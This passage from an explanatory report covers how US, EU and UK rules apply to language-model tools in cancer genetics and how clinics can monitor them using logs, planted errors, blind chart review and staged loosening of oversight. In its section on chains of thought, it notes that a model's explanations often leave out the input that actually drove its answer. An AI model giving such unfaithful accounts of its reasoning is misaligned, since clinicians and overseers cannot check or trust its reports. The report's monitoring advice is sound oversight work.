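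It is less clear whether a model is exempt if Ruth's oncologist types one *BRCA2* variant from a finished report into it and asks what the variant means. In one FDA example of exempt software, a professional enters the result of an authorised test for *EGFR* mutations in lung cancer, and the software lists the matching drugs. The FDA generally accepts test results as medical information if the professional uses them in line with the labelling it requires. But laboratories develop many genetic tests in-house, without FDA authorisation, so these tests have no such labelling. The FDA's example with *BRCA1* status doesn't mention an authorised test, so the guidance can support either answer.

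The same model may also be a medical device in one product and not in another. FDA authority over software depends on how a company designs, describes and markets it, according to Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026). A general chatbot that a geneticist uses to classify variants is therefore in a different legal position from the same model in a product sold for that purpose.

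The FDA regulates some software that suggests treatments as a medical device, but not all. It exempts software that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient's cancer if the oncologist can see why each drug ranks where it does and can open the full studies. Software that produces a similar list of depression treatments counts as a device because users cannot read the full studies or see which of them best match the patient.

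A system that recommends one plan, as Llama did in the Munich study, is harder to exempt from regulation. When a tumour is borderline operable, specialists may reasonably disagree, so more than one option is clinically appropriate and the FDA's promise not to enforce would not apply. The models also did worst on these patients, for whom a single recommendation is most likely to need regulation.

### Whether a chain of thought shows the basis

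None of the FDA's examples include a chain of thought. Whether a chain of thought could satisfy the review condition depends on what the "basis" for a recommendation means.

It could mean whatever caused the output, and one FDA example supports this reading. In that example, a program reads a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. The FDA treats it as a device partly because the professional cannot find out which key variables influenced the recommendations. Likewise, if a copied line in the 58-year-old's notes produced a model's answer and the explanation omits that line, her surgeon has not learned the key variable. Such omissions are common, so a chain of thought would be a poor way to meet the condition.

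"Basis" could also mean the grounds that would justify the recommendation. Most of the FDA's advice fits this reading better. The FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs and sources, show how the patient's facts match the criteria, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the software. Ruth's surgeon can confirm from Ruth's date of birth and the NCCN criterion that she qualifies, without knowing how the model produced its recommendation. A surgeon who has done this is no longer relying primarily on the software, as the statute intends.

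The guidance as a whole seems closer to the reading that a product must show the grounds for its recommendations. On that reading, an unfaithful chain of thought would not disqualify a product that also shows checkable facts and a current rule. But a chain of thought alone would not be enough, because it may omit contrary evidence and does not show how often the system is wrong.

The FDA recommends describing the data behind the software so that professionals can judge whether the data represent their patients. A company that builds on a closed model such as GPT or Claude can describe its own test cases, but it doesn't have a full account of the model's training data. The FDA allows other ways of enabling review, so the product may still be acceptable without that account.

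The larger weakness is that the condition concerns the developer's intent, so a physician who approves an answer every 3.5 seconds, as Color's did, does not change the product's legal status. The FDA says that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation in practice, but it does not require evidence that users catch errors.

The FDA worries about automation bias mainly in urgent decisions. Cooley notes that the only source the agency cites on the subject is a 2004 aerospace conference paper, and suggests that the concern is out of date. But in a newer study, Qazi and colleagues misled doctors with planted errors even though the doctors had about 12 minutes per patient. This is a reason to extend the concern to unhurried decisions.

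### Laboratory duties and the 2025 ruling

Laboratories have a separate regulator, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which administers the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Under CLIA, any facility that examines human material for medical purposes needs a federal certificate.

A laboratory that uses an FDA-cleared test unchanged must verify the test's performance. Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026) explains that a laboratory that develops or modifies a test must itself establish the test's accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. Laboratories must also show several times a year that their tests work properly. A laboratory's director must ensure that its methods are "capable of providing the quality of results required for patient care" (quoted by the Congressional Research Service).

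The CLIA regulations date from 1992 and were not written with language models in mind. But if a model drafts the classification of Ruth's variant, the director is still responsible for the report, not the model or its developer.

Many laboratories also seek accreditation from the College of American Pathologists (CAP), whose inspectors use checklists. *General Applicability of Existing College of American Pathologists Accreditation Requirements* (2025) concludes that these requirements can guide the use of machine learning in tumour DNA testing. The latest checklists also cover people who interpret data away from the laboratory. According to Newitt (2026), the patient's report must identify the remote site by address or code. If that site has its own CLIA certificate, CAP treats it as a separate laboratory.

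It is less clear whether CLIA covers a company that receives only data. Ruth's laboratory might, for example, send her sequence file to a firm that returns a classification and never handles her blood. Epstein Becker Green describes a general consensus, based on CMS guidance, that CLIA does not cover such firms. CMS asked for public comments on the question in July 2026, but the request does not change the rules. Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS RFI* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it had received inquiries about facilities that "review and interpret genetic data".

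The College of American Pathologists opposes expanding CLIA but asks for pathologists to oversee AI in laboratories. In *CLIA’s future is on the table. See our recommendations* (2026), it argues that a laboratory cannot adequately validate or monitor a system if the vendor withholds essential information as proprietary. A laboratory could test a closed model on known variants, but it may not learn when the developer changes the model.

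In 2024, the FDA tried to take a larger role by issuing a rule that treated most laboratory-developed tests as devices. These are tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself, as many genetics laboratories do. On 31 March 2025, a federal court in Texas struck the rule down, holding that Congress had dealt with laboratory tests through CLIA and "vested authority over those regulations in CMS, not in FDA" (quoted in FDA Law Blog's *Federal District Court Vacates FDA’s Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule*, 2025).

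The FDA did not appeal the ruling, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) says removes most, if not all, laboratory-developed tests from FDA regulation. In September 2025, the agency deleted the ten words the rule had added to its regulations. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) estimates that losing the rule saves about $1.4 billion a year but forgoes benefits worth about $3.7 billion. Both figures are very uncertain, and their ranges overlap.

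The ruling left unclear whether the FDA can regulate software used with such tests. Arnold & Porter believes that the FDA may still regulate software components separately, whether they stand alone or form part of the test. Hogan Lovells agrees in *LDTs, IVDs, RUOs, reagents, collection kits, and analytical software* that interpreting software can be a device even if the test is exempt. This view is easiest to accept for a classifier that a company sells to many laboratories. A laboratory that writes its own could argue that the software is part of the testing service, which the court put outside device law. Neither firm cites a decision that settles the point. Arnold & Porter expects enforcement to remain limited.

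A bill that Representative Neal Dunn introduced in May 2026 could settle some of this by declaring that laboratory-developed tests are not devices and expanding CLIA to cover their validity. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union has no equivalent exemption for advice that a professional can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa, so an independent assessor known as a notified body must examine it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could lead to surgery, serious deterioration or death. A commercial tool for choosing Ruth's treatment could therefore face much stricter review than in the United States, even if it showed the oncologist every source.

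Variant classifiers will usually come under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation instead. It puts human genetic tests in class C, the second highest of four risk classes, and these tests also need assessment by a notified body. Hospitals can make and use their own tests under lighter conditions, as long as they do not supply them to other organisations.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret their output and override them. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor the system in use.

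High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and hospitals must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Those logs could help a clinic reconstruct why an insurance agent submitted a deficient request last month. But six months is a short time in genetics, where a missed variant may come to light only when a relative falls ill years later.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as deciding who is eligible for public health services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most of the tools considered here would fall under the later date. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for the listed uses, so a patient would not gain that right merely because her hospital used an AI medical device.

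Great Britain still relies on its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which place much decision support in the lowest risk class and let manufacturers certify it themselves. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale. National Health Service standards require hospitals that deploy health software to assess its hazards and put a qualified clinician in charge of its safety. The UK regulator set up a commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in health care. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

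### What professional bodies ask of users

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) provides the most specific professional guidance. Its 2025 guidance on language models in clinical practice separates tools for patients, tools for clinicians and systems that run in the background. For clinicians' tools, ESMO calls for formal validation, openness about limitations and a human who is accountable for the decision. For background systems, it puts more weight on testing and continuous monitoring by the institution, and it expects clinicians to know when such a system is running. A program that screens records overnight for eligible patients would fall into this last group, so the hospital would be responsible for checking it, as well as the individual doctor.

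ASCO's 2024 principles for AI in oncology are broader. They cover transparency, fairness, accountability and privacy. Under them, both patients and clinicians should know when AI contributes to care, so Ruth should be told that a model drafted her case summary even if her oncologist agreed with every line. ESMO's guidance is of more practical use to a hospital deciding how to supervise a particular system.

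The genetics societies' core documents are older and more general. The 2015 guideline from ACMG and AMP recommends that a board-certified molecular geneticist or pathologist, or someone with equivalent training, interpret clinical genetic test results. It also warns against classifying a variant from prediction software alone. A language model's assessment of a variant should presumably get no more weight than the output of such software, though the papers it finds can count as evidence once a scientist has read them.

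Under the National Society of Genetic Counselors' code of ethics, counsellors should seek enough relevant information for each situation and recognise the limits of their own expertise. This implies that a counsellor using a chatbot should ask about relatives missing from the record, such as an aunt, and should not approve a classification that only a laboratory scientist could judge. Counsellors must work out these applications of the code themselves.

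None of these documents sets a maximum error rate or a minimum review time. A hospital could follow ESMO's advice to name an accountable clinician and still give that person 200 outputs to approve in an hour.

### Who answers for an error

The rules usually identify a person or organisation responsible for each decision. They are much less clear about how to divide the blame when software contributed to a mistake.

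| Step | Who normally answers for the decision | What no rule clearly settles |
|---|---|---|
| Finding patients who need a test | The clinician who sees the patient | Who answers for a patient whom the software missed and nobody reviewed |
| Requesting insurance approval | The clinic for its request, the insurer for its refusal | How the clinic and vendor share blame for a false statement that an agent submitted |
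| Classifying a variant | The laboratory director | How far a data-only company answers for its interpretation, and who must re-examine old reports |
| Listing missing work-up | The treating clinician | How to divide fault if the software's rule misstates the guideline |
| Recommending treatment | The treating oncologist | How far tumour board members answer for advice based on a faulty summary |

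In the United States, malpractice law generally compares a clinician's conduct with that of a reasonably careful colleague. An oncologist who orders the wrong drug cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the model recommended it, and CAP also says that AI cannot be responsible for decisions in patient care. But courts have not yet settled how much checking is reasonable. For example, a surgeon would be hard to blame for missing a fact on page 400 of a chart if the hospital had bought software to summarise charts.

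Responsibility is hardest to assign when the software misses a patient. If it had never flagged Ruth, her doctor could say there was no advice to reject, and the vendor could argue that its product only assists doctors. The hospital is in the best position to prevent the error, because it chose the software and can review a sample of unflagged records. That is a good argument for holding the hospital responsible, but neither the FDA's exemption nor CLIA does so.

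A false statement in an insurance request can lead to government action as well as a claim by the patient. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes that the US Department of Justice is paying more attention to AI in care that Medicare pays for, and advises health care providers to investigate their software vendors. The contract between the clinic and the vendor may decide who pays if there is a penalty or a successful claim.

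Patients in the EU will have a clearer claim against developers under a new product liability directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The patient may still have trouble showing that the software's missed flag, rather than a doctor's later decision, caused the harm.

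Relatives' claims are less certain. In *Pate v. Threlkel* (1995), Florida's Supreme Court held that a doctor could owe a duty to a patient's children over an inherited cancer, but that warning the patient would normally be enough. A New Jersey appeal court went further in *Safer v. Pack* (1996), requiring doctors to take reasonable steps to ensure that the warning reached relatives at risk. Both cases involved a doctor who allegedly should have known of the danger. If software leaves a variant out of Ruth's summary and her oncologist never learns of it, neither decision establishes who would be liable to her daughters.

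## Finding errors after deployment

Ruth's oncologist can warn her daughters about an overlooked variant only if someone discovers the mistake. Some mistakes surface on their own, as when an insurer rejects a form with the wrong date of birth. But when software fails to flag a patient, neither the patient nor her doctor is likely to notice, so the clinic has to search for patients the software missed.

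Suppose a clinic uses a language model to read the records of 1,000 patients and flag those who meet the NCCN criteria for a germline test. A genetic counsellor reviews every flag. The tool has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it finds 95% of those who qualify, and it raises no false alarms. If 200 patients qualify, it flags 190 and misses 10, whose records are among the 810 that nobody checks. The counsellor accepts every flag, so the override rate is zero despite the 10 missed patients.

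### What to log

The clinic needs a log entry for every patient, including the 810 without a flag. The table gives a possible entry for the 58-year-old with breast cancer whose aunt's ovarian cancer appears only on the third page of a referral letter.

| What to log | Example | What the clinic can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A two-page letter, because the scanner dropped the third page | Tell a misreading from a missing page |
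| Model and prompt version | The model's name and date, prompt 7 | Find everyone whom a faulty version assessed |
| Guideline version | NCCN Version 2.2026 | Find everyone to reassess after a revision |
| Output | Does not meet the criteria | Count and sample the patients without a flag |
| Explanation trace | "No relative with ovarian cancer recorded" | See which statement a reviewer could have checked |
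| Clinician's action | None, because nobody reviewed the chart | Calculate the override rate and the time per review |
| Later outcome | Another hospital finds a *BRCA2* variant two years later | Recognise a missed case |

The log should store the exact text that the model received, because the patient's record will change. For example, the model might receive only part of a three-page letter, with the rest added to the record later. If the log only linked to the record, the clinic might then find all three pages and wrongly conclude that the model had misread the letter.

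Outcomes take a long time to reach the clinic, and many never do. The clinic learns about the 58-year-old only because another hospital happened to test her. Test results are also a poor measure of the tool's accuracy, because flagging a patient who qualifies for a test is correct even if the result is negative.

### What a low override rate can mean

A year later, the tool has begun to raise some false alarms, and the counsellor overrides 2% of its flags. That could be because 2% of the flags are wrong and the counsellor catches all of them, or because 10% are wrong and the counsellor catches one in five. The correction rates for Color's Copilot are ambiguous in the same way.

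Planted test cases measure how attentive the reviewer is. Over several weeks, the clinic slips 20 wrong flags for invented patients into the counsellor's queue. If the counsellor rejects nearly all of them, the low override rate is probably good news. If the counsellor rejects only 4, the clinic can estimate the real error rate:

share of flags that are wrong ≈ override rate ÷ share of planted errors caught = 2% ÷ 0.2 = 10%.

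This estimate is rough. A reviewer who catches 4 of 20 planted errors might catch from 6% to 44% in the long run, so between 5% and 35% of the real flags could be wrong. Still, the clinic would know that more than half of the wrong flags were getting through.

The calculation assumes that the counsellor rarely rejects a correct flag and that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. The clinic can copy the planted errors from mistakes in its log, such as an aunt recorded on the wrong side of the family. It should tell staff that planted cases exist, and its software has to block any test order for an invented patient.

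A blind second review checks the tool's output directly. Another counsellor reads a random sample of charts, without seeing the tool's answer or the first counsellor's decision, and decides which patients qualify. If the second counsellor finds that 10% of the flagged patients the first counsellor accepted do not qualify, the first counsellor has probably been approving the tool's mistakes. Blind review also works on unflagged charts, which have no overrides to count.

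A second reading takes much longer than checking flags, and the second reader may be the one who is wrong. In the lung cancer study *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025), two doctors independently read each of 11 records and had to discuss 4 of them to settle the answer. The clinic therefore needs a third person to resolve disagreements before it counts them as errors by the tool.

### How many unflagged charts to read

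If the second counsellor reads 100 of the 810 unflagged charts at random, each missed patient has a 710 in 810 chance of being outside the sample. The chance that all 10 are outside it is about

(710 ÷ 810)¹⁰ ≈ 0.27.

The clinic would therefore find none of its missed patients 27% of the time, and might conclude that there were none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the counsellor would have to read about 210 charts, because (600 ÷ 810)¹⁰ is about 0.05. That is four charts a week for a year.

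The tool may have missed quite a few patients even if a sample of charts contains none. If the clinic reviews 100 charts and finds no missed patients, it can be 95% confident only that the tool missed no more than about 22 people, so the tool's sensitivity could be as low as 90%. If it reviews 210 charts and finds none, the upper limit falls to 9 people and the lower limit on sensitivity rises to 95%.

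More often, the counsellor will find a few missed patients. Three in 210 charts would suggest about 12 among all 810. The clinic can call those three, but it doesn't know who the other nine or so are. To find them, it has to read the remaining 600 charts or fix the fault and run the tool again.

These figures also hold only if the counsellor recognises every patient who qualifies. If the counsellor overlooks one in five, the chance of finding nobody in 210 charts doubles to about 10%.

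### Ancestry and language

An overall sensitivity of 95% can hide a serious failure in one group. If 40 of the 200 patients who qualify speak mainly Spanish, and all 10 missed patients are among them, the tool finds every qualifying patient who speaks English but only 75% of those who speak Spanish.

Comparing how often the tool flags each group will not show whether this is happening, just as it could not explain why GARDE flagged Spanish speakers less often. Reading charts from each group works better and can require few charts. If 120 Spanish speakers have no flag and 10 of them were missed, reading 30 of the 120 charts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missed patient. Getting the same chance from the whole clinic's charts would require reading 210.

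That only works if the clinic has guessed the right group, so it should also keep reviewing a random sample of everyone else's charts. Sensitivity is also hard to estimate in small groups. If only four patients of a particular ancestry qualify in a year and the tool misses one, its sensitivity for them is 75%, but that could easily be due to chance. The clinic would have to pool results from several years or with other clinics.

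A chart review cannot detect some missed cases. For example, Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry counts towards eligibility under the NCCN criteria, but if nobody asked the patient about it, it will be missing from the chart that both the model and the second counsellor use. Somebody should therefore retake the full family history for a few patients in each group, with an interpreter if necessary.

### Retesting after a change

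The clinic may revise its prompt, NCCN may revise its criteria, and the supplier may replace the model. Outputs can also vary when nothing seems to have changed, as an early study of GPT-4 found.

In *Preparing to Integrate Generative Pretrained Transformer Series 4 models into Genetic Variant Assessment Clinical Workflow*, Aronson, Machini and colleagues (2023, since revised) paired 72 articles with variants. They asked GPT-4 whether each article contained experimental evidence about the variant and, if so, whether that evidence suggested the variant was harmful. They ran the test 29 times between December 2023 and February 2024, on three versions of the model. They set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, and later also fixed the starting number for its random choices.

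The answers still varied from day to day and between runs on the same day. Results were more consistent in the last 20 runs, in which GPT-4 found an average of 92.2% of the articles with evidence, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, or about one article per run. But when GPT-4 classified evidence as benign, it was right 76.6% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points. A laboratory that tested it only once could have concluded that it was much more or less accurate than it really was.

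Aronson and colleagues at first assumed that one run would be enough. They caution that random variation may explain an apparent change over time. They add that hospitals usually hear about new model versions but may not hear about updates to the supplier's software around the model. GPT-4 is now old, but Jo and colleagues found similar inconsistency in GPT-5.2's treatment recommendations.

Our invented clinic could keep a fixed set of 200 charts, half from patients who qualify, with answers that its counsellors have agreed on. It would run the tool on them several times before launch to learn how much the results normally vary, then repeat the test every month and after every change to the tool. It should compare the answers chart by chart. If a new model finds five patients that the old one missed but misses five that the old one found, sensitivity stays the same, but the clinic would want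 to know what the five new misses have in common.

When the guideline changes, the agreed answers must also change. If NCCN raised the age limit for breast cancer from 50 to 55, for example, patients aged 51 to 55 whom the tool had correctly left unflagged would now qualify. If the log records the guideline version, the clinic can find these patients and reassess them. After a model upgrade, the clinic can also run the new model on old unflagged charts and have a counsellor read any that it flags.

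### Using models to look for errors

Expert review is expensive. For *CancerGUIDE*, 13 doctors reviewed the records of 121 patients with lung cancer and followed NCCN's flow charts to a recommended treatment for each. A record took an average of 46.5 minutes, which cost about $390 at $500 an hour. Unell and colleagues wanted to know whether disagreement between model outputs could identify likely mistakes at a lower cost.

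They ran each model ten times on every record and counted how often it recommended the same treatment and how many other models agreed. They then fitted a simple statistical model to 70% of the annotated data to relate these counts to accuracy, and used it to score the recommendations in the rest.

The scores had an AUROC of about 0.80 in both the preprint and the version that Unell and colleagues published in 2026, which means a right recommendation would outscore a wrong one about 80% of the time. Agreement between different models was the most useful signal.

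The models of 2025 had to choose exactly the same treatment step as the doctors, and the two best, o3 and GPT-5 at medium effort, did so in only 36% of records. Doctors who read the same records agreed with each other in about 64%. Llama 3.3 70B matched the doctors in 11%, yet its scores had the highest AUROC, 0.98. The researchers attribute this to the model's low accuracy, which made it easy to predict that an answer was wrong.

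Consistency also predicted accuracy much better for some models than for others. The correlation was 0.94 for GPT-5 at medium effort but only 0.13 for DeepSeek R1. A clinic using this method would have to retest it with each new model.

The method also leaves many errors undetected. About 40% of the models' errors occurred at the five points in the guideline where repeated runs of the same model differed most, so a clinic that reviewed only those points would have missed the other 60%.

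A model can also help by proofreading the record itself. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) describes a study in which May and colleagues planted errors in invented discharge summaries, such as a wrong chemotherapy regimen or mismatched laboratory values.

| Reader | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% |
| o4-mini-high | 87.8% |
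| Oncology specialists (average) | 47.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, a model that hospitals can run themselves | 35.6% |

Gemini's result is impressive, and it would make sense to run such a check before the flagging tool reads a record. The specialists' result matters for monitoring too, because a blind second reader may also miss half the errors in a long document. But Targeted Oncology does not report how often the models flagged correct statements, which would determine how much work the alerts create. Real records are also messier than invented ones, and their errors may be less clear-cut.

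Both aids fail when the models make the same mistake. Suppose two models each miss 5% of the 200 patients who qualify, or 10 patients each. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same patient 0.25% of the time, and the clinic would overlook 0.5 patients on average. It would overlook all 10 if both models missed the same patients.

Different models are often likely to make errors on the same charts. If the scanner dropped the third page of the referral letter, which listed a relative with ovarian cancer, ten runs of ten models will all report that the 58-year-old has no such relative. A proofreading model will also miss the error, because the two remaining pages do not contradict each other. The four models that Jo and colleagues tested also differed from the tumour board's decision in some of the same cases. Charts on which models disagree are worth reading in addition to the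 random sample, but agreement is a poor reason to remove a chart from that sample.

### Loosening oversight in stages

Reading everything the tool produces is reasonable for a few months, but doing so indefinitely defeats the tool's purpose. Utah is testing one way to reduce this review. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health's app began prescribing acne creams and gels to adults there without a doctor's visit. The app scores photographs of the patient's face and chooses from eight medicines.

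HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes how physicians review an app's prescriptions in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 400, the app prescribes on its own and a physician reviews the prescriptions every week. After that, physicians review a monthly sample of at least 10%.

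Moving to the next stage depends on results as well as numbers, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The app's prescriptions must match the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time. It must also never miss a "hard stop", a patient it should send to a physician because the drug is unsuitable. The state must approve each step. Nolla remains fully responsible for monitoring under its agreement with the state (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

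Separate conditions for agreement and hard stops are sensible, because an app could average 95% agreement and still make a dangerous prescription. But 100 patients is a small sample. With one prescription each, the app can disagree with the physicians five times and still pass, and an app with a true agreement rate of only 92% would pass about 18% of the time. The strength of the hard-stop test depends on how many unsuitable patients are in the sample. If there are only five, an app that misses one in three such patients has a 13% chance of catching all five.

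Utah set stricter terms for Legion, a company whose software renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, followed by monthly random samples.

The final stage is mainly useful for finding frequent mistakes. If the acne app makes two serious errors in a month, a 10% sample will miss both about 81% of the time. This may be acceptable for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness and peeling.

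The genetics clinic could copy the stages, but it would need a measure other than agreement. Everyone who uses the acne app gets a decision that a physician can review, whereas agreement on the genetics tool's flags doesn't show whether it missed patients who qualify. In the first stage, counsellors would therefore read all 1,000 charts without seeing the tool's answers. If the tool found 190 of the 200 qualifying patients, its true sensitivity would probably be between 91% and 98%. The clinic could then review every flag and 210 random unflagged charts a year. After a major change to the model, it would go back a stage.

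### What real deployments have published

Published results from this kind of monitoring are scarce, particularly for genetics and cancer care. GARDE's developers have counted the patients it found but not those it missed, and the published accounts of Iowa's chart-reading tool give no error rate. Some of the clearest recent figures come from another Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a clinician wrote.

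TechTarget reports that Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician. Physicians also reviewed the recommended renewals and agreed with 91% of them, which means they disagreed with a renewal in about 6 or 7 of every 100 requests. That agreement rate would fall short of the thresholds for both Nolla and Legion, though the three pilots may count agreement differently.

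Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the sample was small, that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and that the state has begun an independent review. The American College of Physicians argued in a letter to Utah's Medical Licensing Board that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe to use independently. The College is right, because some of the physicians may have approved renewals too readily and some disagreements may have been trivial. A low override rate is hard to interpret for the same reason.

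Doctronic did grade its disagreements by risk, which is more informative. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, reports that none was worse than "minor-to-moderate". The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

Success stories are much easier to find. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* quotes Jim Hotaling, a University of Utah surgeon, on an AI tool that found in a young patient's long record that three male relatives had died of sudden cardiac death before the age of 40. Hotaling confirmed this with the patient, who was then treated for a potentially lethal heart rhythm problem. The tool may well have saved a life. But if it had overlooked the three deaths, Hotaling would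 have had no success to report, so such accounts cannot show how often the tool misses something.

### Incident reports and suspension

Nolla must report patient harm to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. Such a deadline suits a bad drug reaction, but in germline testing a hospital may learn of the most serious incident from another hospital's routine letter, reporting that a former patient has ovarian cancer and a *BRCA2* variant.

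Staff should treat every such letter as a possible incident and check how the tool handled the patient's record. A single missed patient may be due to chance, but if the log contains only two pages of a three-page letter, other patients' letters are probably missing pages too. Three months without an incident report, as in the Doctronic pilot, would provide almost no evidence that a germline tool is safe, because a missed patient may not fall ill for years.

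The clinic should decide in advance what would make it suspend the tool. Utah's licensing board objected to the Doctronic pilot after it had started, but the state declined to suspend it. Officials justified this in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) by noting that a physician still reviewed every renewal. The state did remove two drugs from the pilot's list, which shows that a tool's use can be restricted without suspending it.

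The clinic should act immediately on a known fault that affects many patients, such as missing pages or a wrong age limit. For less obvious problems, it could, for example, suspend the tool if the yearly sample of 210 unflagged charts contains six or more missed patients.

| Tool's true sensitivity | Patients missed, of 200 | Chance that the sample triggers suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 2% |
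| 90% | 20 | 41% |
| 80% | 40 | 96% |

With this limit, the clinic would rarely suspend a good tool and would nearly always catch a bad one. It would miss a moderate decline more than half the time, though a second sample six months later would raise the chance of catching it to about 65%.

Switching the tool off is not always the safest response. Even at 80% sensitivity, it finds 160 of the 200 patients who qualify. Before Iowa introduced its tool, only about 15% of eligible men there were getting a test. A clinic with no other way to find patients might be safer returning to the previous version and continuing to review its flags, while warning staff that patients without a flag may still qualify. However, the clinic should immediately stop an agent that submits orders by itself, because its mistakes take effect before anyone can review them.

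### Recalling patients and relatives

Suppose the clinic discovers that for three months its scanner cut off every referral letter after the second page. It can use the log to list the patients whose letters arrived in that period, rescan the letters and rerun the tool. A counsellor then reads the newly flagged charts, along with a random sample of the others in case the tool missed someone both times.

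The 58-year-old is on the new list, so somebody has to call her, explain that the clinic overlooked part of her family history, and offer her an appointment. The clinic should keep her case open until she replies, because a letter could go to an old address. If she has already had surgery or started treatment, her oncologist also needs to know, since the test result could change the rest of her care.

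If she turns out to carry a variant, her relatives need to know. The clinic may not know who they are, and usually needs her permission to contact them. It can give her a letter to pass on, with the name of the variant and details of where relatives can be tested. If she has died by then, her relatives may be the only people the recall can still help, so the clinic should ask patients at the start whom it may contact.

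Recalls after a wrong result can also extend to the patient's relatives. If a laboratory mistook a harmless variant for the cause of a family's cancers, the relatives who tested negative for it also need a call, because their negative results may have falsely reassured them. They may have been tested in other cities, and they will not appear in the clinic's log unless somebody recorded, with their consent, who they were and which laboratory tested them.
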